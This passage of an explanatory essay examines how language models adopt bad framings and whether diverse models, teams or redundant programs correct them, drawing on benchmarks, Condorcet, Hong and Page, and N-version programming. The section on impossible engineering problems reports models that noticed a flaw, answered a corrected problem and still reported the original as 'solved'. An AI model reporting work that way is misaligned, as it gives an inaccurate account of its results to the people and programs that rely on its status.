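Expecting a trick is not irrational either, because text that looks like a riddle usually is one. Fascendini and colleagues consider this defence and reply that, whatever the reason, the models don't check whether the content calls for a trick. That seems fair for most of the nine models, but one is a clear exception.

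| Model | Real riddles recited | Real riddles solved | Edited riddles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
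| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The "recited" column shows how many real riddles each model completed almost exactly when given the first 40% of the words and asked to continue word for word. Models that recited more riddles also solved more of the real ones. For individual riddles, an increase of one standard deviation in recall of the original went with higher odds of solving it (multiplied by 1.43) and lower odds of solving its edited twin (multiplied by 0.76).

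Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it solved 86% of the edited ones. A model can therefore know a riddle by heart without giving the original answer to an edited version. The experiment can't show what Google did differently.

All nine models answered without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out long intermediate steps before answering. The prompt also asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The results are therefore closer to first reactions than to considered answers, and scores with extended reasoning could be quite different.

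### Do different models fall for the same variants?

Adding a second model would not help if all models failed the same altered puzzles. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same company. In each pair, one model used extended reasoning (a *reasoning model*). The table shows how each pair did on the 149 variants. The last column gives the number of variants both models would have missed if their errors were unrelated, calculated by multiplying their error rates.

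| Reasoning model / other model | Both right | Only reasoning model right | Only other model right | Both wrong | Both wrong if unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 / GPT-4o | 41 | 48 | 3 | 57 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 33 | 18 | 44 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 / Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 37 | 25 | 43 | 37 |

In every pair, the models missed the same variants more often than chance would predict. GPT-4o added little to o3, solving only three variants that o3 missed. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 25 that Claude Sonnet 4 missed, even though it did worse overall. Someone who always picked the right answer when either Claude model gave one would have scored 106 out of 149, against 81 for Sonnet 4 alone.

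Each of these comparisons is between models from the same company. For models from different companies, the paper gives only four example puzzles. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models all fail three of them, and only Claude solves the fourth. The examples were chosen because most of the models failed them, so they can't show how often different models fail on the same puzzle. They do show that differently trained models can adopt the same wrong frame, and in the ant puzzle they reached the same wrong number by the same steps.

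Fascendini and colleagues report totals for each model but not which edited riddles each one missed. On the edited riddles, 86.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were correct, compared with 34.6% of Claude Opus 4.6's. If each Opus answer were paired with a Gemini answer, Gemini would therefore be right and Opus wrong in at least about 51% of the pairs. A second model could supply many of the correct answers that Opus misses, but a developer could get the same benefit by using Gemini alone. A mixed pair would beat Gemini only if Opus solved some riddles that Gemini missed, and the totals don't show whether it did.

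### Frames that come with the question

A model can also take on a bad frame from the person asking. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, wrote many versions of the same question about 756 situations in law, medicine, finance and household robotics. One situation involves a person who wants to bring a small claims case against a national chain. The branch they dealt with has closed, and they don't know whom to name in the claim. Legal experts label this a question about courts, and a tempting wrong label is "consumer". The test can push a model towards a wrong label at three levels:

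- At the *root* level, the question itself names the wrong label, as in "Is this a consumer question?"
- At the *propositional* level, a multiple-choice question stays neutral but comes with a reason that points to the wrong label, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the store.
- At the *global* level, the question both gives the misleading reason and names the wrong label.

On neutral multiple-choice questions, nine open models got between 55% and 62% right. When a leading question named a wrong label, accuracy ranged from 28% for Mistral 7B to 61% for Llama 3.1 70B. When the models were given a misleading reason without a leading question, all nine did better than on the neutral questions, scoring between 67% and 85%. Perhaps even a misleading reason contains useful information about the case. With both the reason and the leading question, accuracy was 35% to 59%, similar to the results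 with the leading question alone.

Larger models were less swayed by a label in the question. When the question included a wrong label, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got 34% right and the 70-billion version got 61%. When the question included the right label, the smaller version did better, with 84% against 67%. The smaller version seems to have followed whichever label it was given.

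Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every version of a question correctly. On yes/no questions, no model did so for any situation. This is a strict test, because each situation came with at least 54 yes/no versions. A model that got each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would still get at least one wrong in 42% of the situations. Half of the versions used negations such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", to which a plain "yes" is ambiguous. The models averaged only 52% to 61% on the yes/no versions, where guessing would give 50%, so they had trouble with the task itself as well as with the framing.

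Most of this is a framing effect rather than a framing error, because every multiple-choice question includes the right label among its options. The test measures how far a model leans towards an answer someone has named, and gives little evidence of whether it can find an answer nobody has named. The models were also limited to 16 tokens (word fragments) per answer, which left no room to reason. Larger commercial models that reason first may well do better.

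Outside multiple-choice tests, people often frame a question by telling one side of a story. The ELEPHANT test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It scores replies from models and people for *social sycophancy*, which includes accepting the asker's possibly mistaken framing.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that measures like this partly measure politeness. They took human comments that told the poster they were in the wrong, and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite them to engage more with the poster's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic on validation, indirectness, positivity and acceptance of the poster's framing.

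The total combines four measures, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the framing measure. Commercial chatbots also tend to be politer than Reddit commenters, so a difference in their sycophancy scores may partly reflect tone. A model's conclusion is better evidence of whether it has accepted a premise. For example, if a poster asks how to make a flatmate apologise when the flatmate did nothing wrong, a model can sympathise at length and still reject the premise that an apology is owed.

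### Noticing a flaw and reporting it

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) measured separately whether models notice a bad premise and whether they act on it. They used 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version in which one changed detail makes the problem physically impossible. They asked the models to solve each problem and finish with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", without warning them that a problem might be flawed.

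In one pair, a 7.8-metre beam carries two loads and rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. An engineer can work out from the loads and dimensions that the left end lifts off the bed by 3.49 mm, and in the valid version a gauge reading matches this. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm, which is impossible.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra calculated the uplift, pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Three models from Anthropic reported "solved", each in a different way:

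- Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored the gauge and solved what was left.
- Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the reading without questioning it.

Fable 5.1 mentioned the problem with the gauge in its reply, but a program that read only the status would pass the numbers on as a normal solution.

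Fable 5.1's behaviour was typical of recent Claude models that failed to reject a flawed problem. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model answered a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. In five of those 11, the model mentioned its correction only in the accompanying prose, not in the structured answer. In terms of the three steps of correction, these models recognised the fault but did not adopt the conclusion that followed.

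Sonnet 5 failed earlier, rejecting only 3 of the 30 flawed problems. In 14 cases, it ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. AI raters made these classifications, and no human expert has checked them.

Skill at mechanics didn't guarantee that a model would reject a flawed problem. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the valid problems but rejected 7 of the flawed ones.

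Correcting a mistake in the question and then answering it is often helpful. If a customer writes "meters" where only millimetres make sense, a good engineer will usually mention it and carry on with the job. The model that read "clockwise" as "a direction" in the ant problem did much the same. But whether the correction is right depends on which part of the question is wrong, and a model can't always tell. In the beam problem, the error could equally have been a faulty gauge or wrongly stated loads.

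The form that the models had to fill in was itself a poor frame, because a model that had found the flaw and knew how to fix it had to choose between "solved" and "cannot solve", and neither fits well. Yang and Wang later offered four Claude models the status "flawed" instead of "cannot solve", and asked them to name the defect and explain it. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 9, and so did Opus 5, up from 12. But the change did some harm on valid problems. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of them, down from 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25, down from 29.

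These results can be unstable. Opus 5 rejected 12 of the 30 problems in this run, but it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in earlier runs with the same prompt. The experimenters can't tell whether Anthropic changed the model in between or whether its results vary this much anyway.

### What "Wait" recovers

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models notice mistakes in their own replies by planting the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the mistake was in the user's message, and the model replied to it. In the other, the mistake was at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continued from there. The mistakes ranged from trivial slips, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

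The measure compares the model's accuracy in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is in the model's own reply ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when a mistake appears in the user's message, and in 40% when the same mistake appears in its own reply, its blind spot is 50%. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning the models corrected mistakes in their own replies only about a third as often as the same mistakes in the user's messages.

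The models had the knowledge to do better, because the mistake and the question were identical in both conditions. Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the planted mistake and let the model continue. This cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would reduce a blind spot of 64.5% to about 7%. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the mistakes in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it achieved with reasoning switched on.

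The likely cause is that developers often tune models on polished example answers, in which nobody makes a mistake and then corrects it. Tsui searched several popular tuning datasets for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", which often signal a change of mind. The typical example contained none in ordinary datasets, but in two datasets made from the output of reasoning models it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning-model output reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models themselves had little or no blind spot.

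Another way to get the same benefit is to show a model its own work as if someone else had done it, which is roughly what fresh-context review does. So if a second model catches a mistake that the first one left alone, the reason may be that the mistake wasn't in the second model's own reply, rather than that the models differ. A new session with the first model might have caught it too.

### When no line is wrong

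These results show that models often fail to correct planted errors that they are able to correct. A model that looks again at a planted error has a wrong line to find, and the other condition has already shown that the model can fix it. The lift engineers' report contains no wrong line, so we can't conclude from these results that "Wait" would also have led them to mirrors.

Even errors that are on the page are harder for a model to find when it made them itself. Tsui collected models' own mathematical and factual errors and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the missed errors probably came from gaps in knowledge, which presenting the work as someone else's wouldn't fix, so Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on how much ability goes unused. They still suggest that planted errors are unusually easy to recover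 from. The biases that lead a model to make an error will often make it look right on a second reading. That should be at least as true of framing errors, but this is an inference because the experiment didn't separate them from other errors.

More elaborate instructions also help most when the clue is in the text. For the altered puzzles, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a long prompt that told models to read the problem twice, identify the question, list the given information and check the answer against the question. It also forbade memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations that the problem didn't state. Five open models improved by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The best, Qwen, went from 49.7% to 56.4% correct, and the other four still got more than 60% of the altered puzzles wrong. Because the prompt contained so many instructions, the experiment can't show how much of the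 gain came from restating the problem.

Yang and Wang had more success when they told models to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data. With this instruction, five Claude models rejected 43 of 45 flawed engineering problems. But the instruction specifies the kind of fault to look for, as counting runs does in the coin example. A model told to check the lift problem for contradictory data would presumably find none.

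A user who doesn't know what is missing might ask the model to consider the problem from someone else's point of view. For the lift, "answer as a psychologist" could work very well, but only if the user thinks of psychologists. Asking for a different viewpoint can also strengthen the original frame. In their work on moral advice, Isley and colleagues found that prompting models to be more receptive to the asker can make them defer more. They avoided this by first anchoring each model to its own independent judgment. A model that takes on the asker's perspective before forming its own view may end up with the asker's frame.

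Reasoning models change direction without any such prompt. A trace full of "But", "Alternatively" and "Wait" can read like an argument between several people, and these changes of direction do help correct errors already in the trace. Like repeated samples, though, they all come from the same trained model, so they may never bring up an idea that the model rarely mentions. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned at length about the altered puzzles, yet each got about 40% of the variants wrong, even though the decisive detail was in the question.

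## Why should a varied group do better than one reasoner?

A second, differently trained model could help in two ways. It may make different mistakes, so a vote or an average cancels some of them, or it may propose an answer the first model would never have reached. Mathematicians, economists and software engineers worked out both arguments before chatbots existed, and also found when each one fails.

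### Votes and averages

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for voting in 1785. His jury theorem is about voters choosing between two answers, one of which is right. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

If three voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such voters, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. But if the three voters always agree, the majority is right only 70% of the time, which is no better than one voter alone.

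Three voters who are each right 70% of the time can also do better by majority vote than voters who err independently, or worse than voters who always agree. If no two of them are ever wrong on the same question, the majority is always right. If exactly two are wrong whenever anyone is, the majority is right only 55% of the time. Individual accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the group's accuracy unless we know how the voters' errors overlap.

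The theorem also implies that when independent voters are each more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote does worse than a single voter. If three voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further. A group that is good on average can still be more likely to be wrong on a particular question. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all gave the same wrong answer, 3/4, to the altered ant puzzle, so a vote among them would also have been wrong.

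Averaging numerical guesses has a similar limit, which follows from a little algebra. Call the truth t, the guesses x₁ to xₙ, and their average m. Each guess misses the truth by (xᵢ − m) + (m − t). Squaring this and averaging over the group makes the cross term disappear, because the guesses' deviations from their own average add up to zero. This leaves:

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

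The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the guesses. Here are two groups guessing a quantity whose true value is 100:

| Guesses | Average individual squared error | Spread | Squared error of the group's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80, 90, 130 | 467 | 467 | 0 |
| 140, 150, 160 | 2,567 | 67 | 2,500 |

The first group's average is exactly right, although no member's guess is. The second group's members all guess too high, perhaps because they all forgot the same deduction. Averaging removes the small differences between their guesses but leaves the shared error, and the guess of 140 is closer to the right answer than the group's average.

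Different guesses help a group only if they are wrong in different directions without being much more wrong, so more spread is not always better. Adding someone who guesses 500 to the first group greatly increases the spread, but it increases the individual errors even more, and the average moves from 100 to 200.

Averaging can't produce a value outside the range of the guesses, and voting can't select an answer that nobody gave. If every engineer proposes a motor, either method can only yield a motor.

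### Teams that pass a problem along

Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) describes a group of agents that search for a solution together. Each agent has a way of representing the problem and a method of searching within that representation. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that "diversity" here means differences in how people encode a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences in race, gender or age.

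An agent starts from a proposal, looks for improvements, and stops when it can't find any. Where it stops depends on its representation. An engineer who describes each remedy by motor power and number of lifts will try a slightly stronger motor next, and no small change to those numbers leads to mirrors. Someone who describes remedies by what passengers do while they wait may need only a small change to reach mirrors. *The Logic of Diversity* suggests picturing the agents taking turns, each starting where the last one stopped.

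An invented example shows how a team can beat its best members. Suppose there are four remedies for the lift, and the owner would score fresh paint at 20, a faster motor at 60, staggered lunch breaks at 80 and mirrors at 100. The table shows which remedy each of three people reaches when working alone from each starting point.

| Starting point | Senior engineer | Junior engineer | Psychologist |
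| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh paint (20) | Staggered lunches | Staggered lunches | Fresh paint |
| Faster motor (60) | Staggered lunches | Faster motor | Faster motor |
| Staggered lunches (80) | Staggered lunches | Staggered lunches | Mirrors |
| Mirrors (100) | Mirrors | Mirrors | Mirrors |
| Average score reached | 85 | 80 | 70 |

The psychologist scores lowest of the three alone. But the two engineers together average only 85, because the junior engineer can't improve on anything the senior one produces. The senior engineer and the psychologist average 100. When they start from fresh paint, the engineer gets to staggered lunches, and the psychologist gets from there to mirrors. The junior engineer and the psychologist average 90. A pair drawn at random therefore averages 91.7, which beats the two engineers, even though they have the best individual scores.

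In the fresh-paint case, neither the senior engineer nor the psychologist would have thought of mirrors on their own. In *Making the Difference*, Page distinguishes this from a portfolio effect, in which a group gains because it has several separate attempts. Here, combining their methods led to an idea that separate attempts would have missed.

Hong and Page's theorem says that a random team will outperform a team of the best individuals under conditions that amount to the following:

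- Every agent recognises an improvement, and never ends up with a worse solution than it started with.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, some agent in the population can improve on it.
- One kind of agent has a higher average score than all the others.
- The organiser draws agents from a population in which every kind has some chance of turning up, and both the team and the pool of candidates are large enough.

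The proof follows fairly directly from these conditions. In a large enough pool, the top scorers will all be copies of the single best kind of agent, and copies get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team will very probably include an agent who can improve on each imperfect solution, so the team stops only at the best one. In earlier computer models by the same researchers, random groups of 10, 20 and 40 outperformed the best solvers on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*.

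In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls the paper's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and presents it as a misuse of mathematics. She also stresses how much the result depends on drawing the team at random. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), replies that her mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds her discussion of randomness valuable. The philosopher Daniel Singer disputes her point about randomness in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019).

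The lift example supports Singer's view. An owner who deliberately picks the senior engineer and the psychologist gets 100, while an owner who draws a pair at random gets 91.7. The random draw helps only because it sometimes puts people with different methods together. But an owner who doesn't know who gets stuck where can't pick deliberately, so a random draw may be the best available way to get different methods.

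Even a valid theorem may have little bearing on real teams. This one depends mostly on its third condition, which guarantees that for any obstacle, somebody in the population can get past it. Someone with an unsolved problem has no such guarantee. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the computer models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when. The results also depend on how the solutions' values are arranged. Hong and Page assigned the values at random, so a good solution was no more likely than a bad one to have good neighbours. When good solutions lie near other good ones, simulated teams of the best performers do better than random teams, although enlarging the pool of search methods can reverse this.

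Despite these faults, the model comes closer to the problem of framing than vote counting does. Condorcet's voters choose between two given answers, whereas Hong and Page's agents can find different answers from the same starting point, so one can propose something that another would never reach. Of the three steps of correction, the model explains how diversity helps with proposing.

The theorem takes the other two steps for granted by assuming that all the agents share one scale of value and adopt every improvement. Under those assumptions, the engineers in the example accept mirrors as soon as the psychologist mentions them. If the engineers judged solutions by seconds saved, the pair would stop at staggered lunches. A team whose members represent a problem differently may well disagree about what counts as a better solution, and the theorem doesn't cover teams that disagree in this way.

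### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In *N-version programming*, several teams of software engineers write separate programs for the same task, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority output. Engineers first proposed this in 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), which adds that cheap code from language models has led people to experiment with it again. Engineers hoped that programs written independently would fail independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on one in a million.

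Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. Each of 27 students wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program.

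The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that they had good reason to trust. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 127 times. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

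A shared teacher can't explain the common failures, because every common fault the researchers had found by then involved programs from both universities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that had several faults in common with others.

One of the shared faults was a small framing error. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which some students did by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if this angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student left out the 180-degree case. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

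Another fault shows that a shared assumption needn't lead to shared failures. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, yet two or more of them failed on the same test only eight times. The coincident failures alone would have given little reason to suspect that four people had made the same mistake.

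Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misstated what it did. The study's original conclusion was limited to one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of experience outside their degrees. It rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but did not claim that extra versions are useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that groups of three programs from the experiment, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were much less reliable than some of the individual programs.

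### Why independent people fail together

The students didn't copy from each other, but their programs still failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson suggested that this happened because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch most of the unusual slips, leaving the mistakes that many people make.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already modeled the first idea mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. For each input x, let the difficulty θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on x. If two people work separately, their programs fail independently on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)².

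But users run a program on many inputs, and some are harder than others. Suppose half the inputs are easy, with a failure probability of 0.02, and half are hard, with a failure probability of 0.18. A program then fails on 10% of inputs overall. If two programs failed independently across all inputs, both would fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. Instead, they fail together on 0.02² = 0.04% of easy inputs and 0.18² = 3.24% of hard ones, which averages to 1.64%.

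The extra 0.64% is the variance of the difficulty, and the general formula for two programs is:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

A variance is never negative, so programs written independently in this sense never fail together less often than chance predicts. They match chance only if every input is equally hard. Failures can be dependent even when the programmers never spoke to each other, because one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. When one program fails, the input is hard with probability 90%, which raises the chance that the second program also fails from 10% to 16.4%.

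When some inputs are harder than others, a majority vote can need many more programs to reach the same reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a single program fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and the designer wants a majority vote that fails on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but seventeen are needed with the varying difficulty that the illustration assumes.

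On some inputs, adding programs also makes the majority more likely to fail. If 60% of programs fail on a certain input, the majority of three will fail on it 64.8% of the time, and a larger group will do worse. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse, applied to one input at a time. A program population can have a tiny overall failure rate and still contain such inputs. In another of the paper's illustrations, they keep the failure rate from falling below five in a million, however many programs vote.

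The model does not distinguish between an input that is hard because it needs delicate arithmetic and one that is hard because most people forget that a case exists. Both kinds of difficulty are measured by the same θ. Applying the model to framing errors is therefore an inference, though a natural one. For example, the tenants' complaint would have a difficulty close to 1 for a population of lift engineers.

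### A second method

If everyone finds the same inputs hard, asking more people of the same kind has limited value. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, for instance in different programming languages or with different testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, because what is hard for one may be easy for another, as Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, also explain. For methods A and B, the variance gives way to a covariance, which measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together:

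P(both fail) = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose method B reverses the difficulties in the earlier example, so that its programs have an 18% chance of failing on each input that is easy for A and a 2% chance on each input that is hard for A. Each program still fails 10% of the time. But on every input, the chance that a program from A and a program from B both fail is 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%.

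| Second program's method | Both programs fail |
| --- | --- |
| Same method as the first | 1.64% |
| Different method with unrelated difficulties | 1.00% |
| Different method with reversed difficulties | 0.36% |

The second program is equally accurate in all three rows, so a developer couldn't choose which one to add by accuracy alone. Even a less accurate program could be the better choice. If the reversed method failed on 36% and 4% of the inputs, twice as often as before, the pair would still fail together only 0.72% of the time.

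Only measuring how much two methods' errors overlap can show whether they differ in the right way. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), who analysed the faults in the student programs, concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent the faults behind correlated failures. Studying at a different university evidently didn't change which cases the programmers forgot. Two companies' language models might be different methods in Littlewood and Miller's sense, or, if their training is similar enough, they might differ about as little as two students on the same course.

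The figures in the table also hold only if one correct program is enough. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a nuclear protection system in which either of two programs can shut the plant down, so the system fails to respond only if both programs fail to respond. The lift owner, however, has to choose if one adviser says "motor" and the other says "mirrors".

He at least knows that they disagree, and engineers have used such warnings well. Knight and Leveson describe railway software around Gothenburg that turns the signals red whenever its two programs give different results. In the example above, when one program fails, a second program written by the same method gives the correct result, and so exposes the failure, 83.6% of the time. A program with reversed difficulties does so 96.4% of the time. Two models might similarly alert a user to a framing error that neither could correct.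 No warning appears when both give the same wrong answer, and a user who takes their agreement as confirmation may then be worse off than with one model.

Adding more programs doesn't help with an input that every method gets wrong. If 1% of inputs are like this, a system of two programs and a system of two hundred will both fail at least 1% of the time. For language models, the corresponding figure is the co-failure rate (β), the share of questions that every model in a pool answers wrongly.

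In N-version programming, a fault in the specification could produce such inputs, because every team works from the same document. Knight and Leveson tried to rule this out by using a specification already debugged in an earlier experiment. Aircraft makers can't start from a debugged specification, and they have disagreed about whether to use diverse software. Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted conversations between software engineers and system engineers, an important way of catching mistakes in the requirements.

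## Do different models make different mistakes?

Littlewood and Miller showed with algebra that a second program is most useful when it does well on the inputs where the first often fails. Only measurement can show whether two companies' language models differ in this way. Several researchers have given many models the same questions and compared their wrong answers. They counted wrong answers of every kind, so applying their results to framing errors is an inference.

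### Wrong together, or wrong alike

Two models can be wrong on the same questions, and they can also give the same wrong answer. These need separate measures.

The error correlation, φ, measures how strongly two models tend to be wrong on the same questions. Score each model 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and call their error rates e₁ and e₂. Then φ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores:

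φ = (share of questions both get wrong − e₁e₂) ÷ √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

φ is 0 if the errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always coincide. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 9% of questions. If φ is 0.4, both will be wrong on 17.4%, so when one model is wrong, the other will also be wrong 58% of the time.

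*Agreement when both err* is the share of jointly missed questions on which two models give the same wrong answer. It can be high even when φ is low. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions, but only two of the same ones, and their wrong answers match on both. Their agreement when both err is 100%, yet each model correctly answers 98 of the 100 questions the other misses. φ is therefore more useful to a developer looking for corrections. Agreement when both err matters for noticing failures, because when two models give different wrong answers, the disagreement shows that something is wrong.

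### The same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The last column shows how often they would match if each picked a wrong option at random.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both err | Random wrong answers |
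| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The most surprising pair was Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. When both were wrong, comparing their answers would almost never have revealed the error.

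Models can match more often than the random figure even when they choose independently, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that miss it pick them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Two such models choosing independently would match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with a baseline that accounts for this. The baseline is built from the models' error rates and how tempting each question's wrong options are. In two of the four examples the paper shows in detail, the models matched less often than this baseline.

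Such a correction makes sense for testing whether two models are unusually alike, but it removes shared errors that matter when deciding whether to add a second model. If all models tend to choose the same wrong option, any panel of them will too.

Goel and colleagues (2025) use a more detailed measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Like agreement when both models err, it adjusts for accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, but it also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Suppose one model gives 51% to a motor and 49% to an extra lift, while another gives 49% to the motor and 51% to the lift. Their chosen answers differ, but a measure based on probabilities gives this case almost the same score as one in which both models lean slightly towards the motor.

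Both teams found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In the HELM regression by Kim, Garg and colleagues, when two models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and about 52% of the time if each is one standard deviation below. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, accuracy makes less difference (about 45% for the more accurate pair and 39% for the less accurate one), while a shared company adds 7 points and a shared base architecture adds 8.

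The accuracy effect could mean that better models are converging on the same habits. It could also arise from the questions that remain once a model has mastered the easy ones. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions, and good models all give the same correct answer to those 20. Those questions make up 5% of the errors for a model marked wrong on 400 questions, but 20% for a model marked wrong on 100. Measured agreement would then rise with accuracy, even if the models' real mistakes were no more alike.

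### Nine judges, 2.18 votes

The effective number of votes, n_eff, turns a correlation into a panel size. If *k* voters have errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, then:

n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine voters count as nine independent voters when φ is 0 and as one when φ is 1. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it describes how much averaging reduces random error when the people surveyed resemble each other.

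Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whichever label most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average φ of 0.391, so:

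n_eff = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18

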